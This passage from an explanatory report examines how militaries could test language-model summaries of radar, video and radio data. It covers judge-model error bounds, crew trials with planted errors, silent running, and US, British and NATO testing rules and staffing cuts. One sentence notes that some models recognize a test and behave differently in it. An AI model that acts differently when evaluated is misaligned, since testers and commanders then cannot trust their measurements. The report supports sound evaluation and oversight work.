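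A judge that misses errors makes a clean result less convincing. If it catches 70 percent of serious errors and reports none in 3,000 summaries, the upper bound on the serious error rate is 3 / (3,000 × 0.7), or 0.14 percent. Testers could bring the bound back to 0.1 percent with about 4,300 summaries, but only if the judge misses errors at random. If the judge and the summarizer both misread turns in drone video, more trials with the same judge will not reveal the problem.

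Clearer criteria can help in testing these systems. Okada, Oba and Yanai (2026), in *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!*, studied reports on cyberattack alerts, which also turn machine data into text for people who must act. They built a checklist from 13 public guidelines and interviews with 15 practitioners. It covers, for example, whether the report makes its main conclusion clear, states its assumptions and prioritizes the next actions. Language models that used the checklist within the researchers' framework matched veteran analysts' ratings more closely than earlier automatic methods did. Okada and colleagues caution that a general language model may not match experts' judgment without such specialized knowledge.

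A checklist cannot supply ground truth, so ordinary code should compare the positions, times and courses in each summary with the exercise records. The judge model should assess only the wording. Human experts should also score a random sample that includes summaries the judge model approved, because checking only the ones it flagged would not reveal the errors it missed.

### Run it silently, then keep testing

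After these trials, a unit can run the system alongside its current practice without showing the summaries to anyone making decisions. Software saves each summary with its inputs, and testers later compare the summary with the staff's log and with whatever they can learn about the boats. At 30 summaries a day, collecting 3,000 would take 100 days.

Silent running exposes the model to real faults in the data feed at little risk. But an attack on a harbor is rare, so the 100 days might not include one. The staff may also never learn what an unidentified boat was doing. And because nobody acts on the summaries during silent running, it measures only the first part of the team formula.

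Any change of model, prompt or data feed can affect the errors a system makes, so a unit that can choose among eight models, three prompts and four combinations of feeds has 96 systems to test. Testers can repeat the model's automatic trials overnight, using the old scenarios to find new failures and adding new scenarios to check that developers have not just tuned the system to the old set. A new model also requires some crew trials, because its errors may be more convincing even if they are rarer.

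*DoD Manual 5000.101* asks programs to define in advance what will trigger new tests. It also tells test organizations to support returning to an earlier version if performance becomes a problem. Returning requires the unit to keep the earlier version, which may be impossible if a supplier withdraws it.

Probasco and colleagues would also test the people who use the system. They recommend exams and practical training for operators, frequent or continuous certification of whole units, and an AI safety officer in each unit. Commanders would set conditions for using a system and stop using it when those conditions no longer held. The paper cites a training program at the US agency for satellite and map intelligence as an early example of user certification. The recommendations are based on military safety practice and AI research, but the paper does not test whether they reduce errors.

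### What the trials could miss

Exercises can change how crews behave, because participants expect more attacks in an afternoon than a harbor may see in a decade. They may accept the word "armed" in a summary too easily, or check summaries more carefully than they would in the sixth hour of a quiet watch. Longer trials with mostly harmless boats would reduce this problem, but they need more crew time for each planted error.

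The most realistic radar, video and radio recordings are often classified, so outside researchers cannot check the scoring or repeat the test. A force could publish its methods, number of trials and error rates without releasing the recordings. In 2024 Scale AI received a one-year Pentagon contract to create test sets for military uses of language models (DefenseScoop, 2024). The company's example was organizing findings from after-action reports. A test of that task is easier to publish than one on live sensors, but much less relevant to a watch officer.

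Some models can also recognize a test and behave differently in it, so the trials should look as much like ordinary work as possible.

### Do US rules cover summaries?

The best-known rule, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, requires realistic testing of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", so it probably does not apply to a separate summarizer that only describes a boat to an officer.

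The directive could cover the same software if it were part of a weapon. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapon systems that identify possible targets, point them out to operators or rank selected targets, as long as a person decides what to attack. A summarizer built into a harbor gun's targeting system could therefore qualify. If it did, its developers would have to test it under realistic conditions, retest it after changes and monitor it for new problems. It is less clear whether the directive covers a platform such as Maven, which supports targeting but also has many other uses.

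*DoD Manual 5000.101* covers AI in many kinds of military systems, including those that are not weapons, but it does not apply to generative AI. The Pentagon planned to extend it once test procedures for such models had matured. Yet the manual's instructions for test plans already mention hallucinations as a possible hazard.

The Pentagon's guidance specific to generative AI is less strict. CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024) announced a set of questions and tools for project leaders, including 33 tools missing from its earlier toolkit for AI in general. A prescreening guide helps them decide whether generative AI suits the task, and further assessments cover the project from design to use. The announcement mentions no maximum error rate or mandatory trial with crews. CDAO described the earlier toolkit, on which this one is based, as a voluntary process.

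Developers can also consult the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), which offers technical advice for tests during development. *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, from the same Department of Defense office, says that comprehensive testing has become difficult for many AI components and that the methods are still emerging.

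Congress has ordered the department to fill part of this gap. Section 1533 of the 2026 defense act requires it to form a team to oversee the assessment of AI models and write a department-wide framework, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* gives June 2026 as the deadline for forming the team and June 2027 for the framework, which must include performance standards and testing procedures. The department must assess its major AI systems by 2028, and the team must disband by 2030, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025).

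The same act has separate rules for intelligence agencies, which matter for cases like the false report about the Chinese ship. The agencies must track how well their AI performs and, according to Lawfare, set risk-based testing standards for common uses. Tech Policy Press notes that these standards cover publicly available models such as ChatGPT and Gemini. Neither account says whether the tests must include readers working under a deadline.

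### Fewer testers and a faster schedule

The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which wrote the manual, has lost much of its staff. Congress created the office in the 1980s to judge weapons independently of the officials who buy them. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it cut to 46 people, about half its previous size.

Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, later examined the effects of the cuts. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that, because of the cuts, weapons were reaching troops with "undocumented shortfalls" in areas such as effectiveness. In August 2026 the Pentagon also stopped publishing its weapons testing reports. It says the cuts to the testing office will save money, while critics warn of costly mistakes (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons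 testing reports amid oversight concerns*). These accounts concern weapons in general, but a smaller testing office has fewer people to develop the missing procedures for generative AI.

The AI Acceleration Strategy of January 2026 made it easier to skip tests. Kane and Chaudhry write that it created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements not set by law. The board could therefore waive much of the department's own test policy, but not the assessments that Congress ordered in Section 1533.

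A presidential memorandum in June 2026 repeated the demand to deploy new models within about a month. It also called for reliable and controllable AI, but according to Kane and Chaudhry it named no office to ensure this and provided no money for it. In May, the department had increased the number of suppliers approved for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. Kane and Chaudhry see no matching growth in the staff and facilities for evaluating these suppliers' models.

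Thirty days is enough for thousands of automatic trials if the scenarios and ground truth already exist, but it is too short for the 100 days of silent running in the harbor example and leaves little time to recruit crews and plant errors. To meet the deadline, a force would need a permanent test center with crews on call.

CDAO, the office responsible for the generative AI guidance, became the Super Intelligence Office after an order from President Trump. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that experts want the office to share more information with the public, as CDAO used to do.

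### Britain and NATO

Britain's rules cover summaries more clearly. In November 2024 the Ministry of Defence issued *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, a directive that covers AI throughout the ministry, including systems that are not weapons. It requires teams to assess and manage risks over a system's whole life and makes senior officials responsible for AI in their organizations. However, it does not prescribe a planted-error trial or a maximum error rate for summaries.

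In 2021, NATO adopted principles for responsible use of AI, including reliability and traceability. Its revised 2024 strategy called for an alliance-wide network for testing AI. Member states still decide how to test their own systems, so two allies could share a summary from a model that only one of them had tested. Neither Britain nor NATO appears to have published error rates for summaries of live sensor data.

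### Field early or test first?

Supporters of early fielding can argue that no test will anticipate everything users do with a language model. A long trial may also end after the model it examined has been replaced. During the trial, staff without the tool continue to miss things, and rivals gain experience. The Pentagon's task force on generative AI urged the department in its final recommendations to keep running rapid pilots with test teams inside them (summary in CDAO 2024). Kane and Chaudhry, who criticize the current approach, agree that many of the old barriers were overdue for removal. They also argue that generative models change too often for one test before fielding to be enough.

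One reason not to field a system early is that its users would have to learn from mistakes about real targets. If each of 1,000 targets depended on one summary and the team acted on errors at a rate of 0.36 percent, it would make three or four such mistakes on the first day. The staff might not learn from them, because omissions can go unnoticed and in war nobody may be able to establish what a destroyed building contained. Early failures can also turn users against a tool. Kane and Chaudhry warn that if nobody has mapped how a model fails, operators learn to distrust it and stop using it.

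The argument for learning from a system while it is in use is strongest when people can reverse a decision and soon find out whether it was right. Sending a patrol boat to look at an unidentified vessel meets both conditions, but firing at the vessel can't be reversed. A force could therefore use the model's summaries for patrols after automatic trials and a short crew test, and require the full test program before the summaries influence a strike.

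Probasco and colleagues recommend that units document incidents and share at least some of them publicly, so that other forces and civilian users can avoid the same mistakes. A House Armed Services Committee draft for the 2027 defense bill includes a program for reporting AI incidents and a framework for deploying models rapidly. A useful incident report on a wrong summary would need to include the model version, the prompt, the inputs, the time available and what the reader checked before acting.
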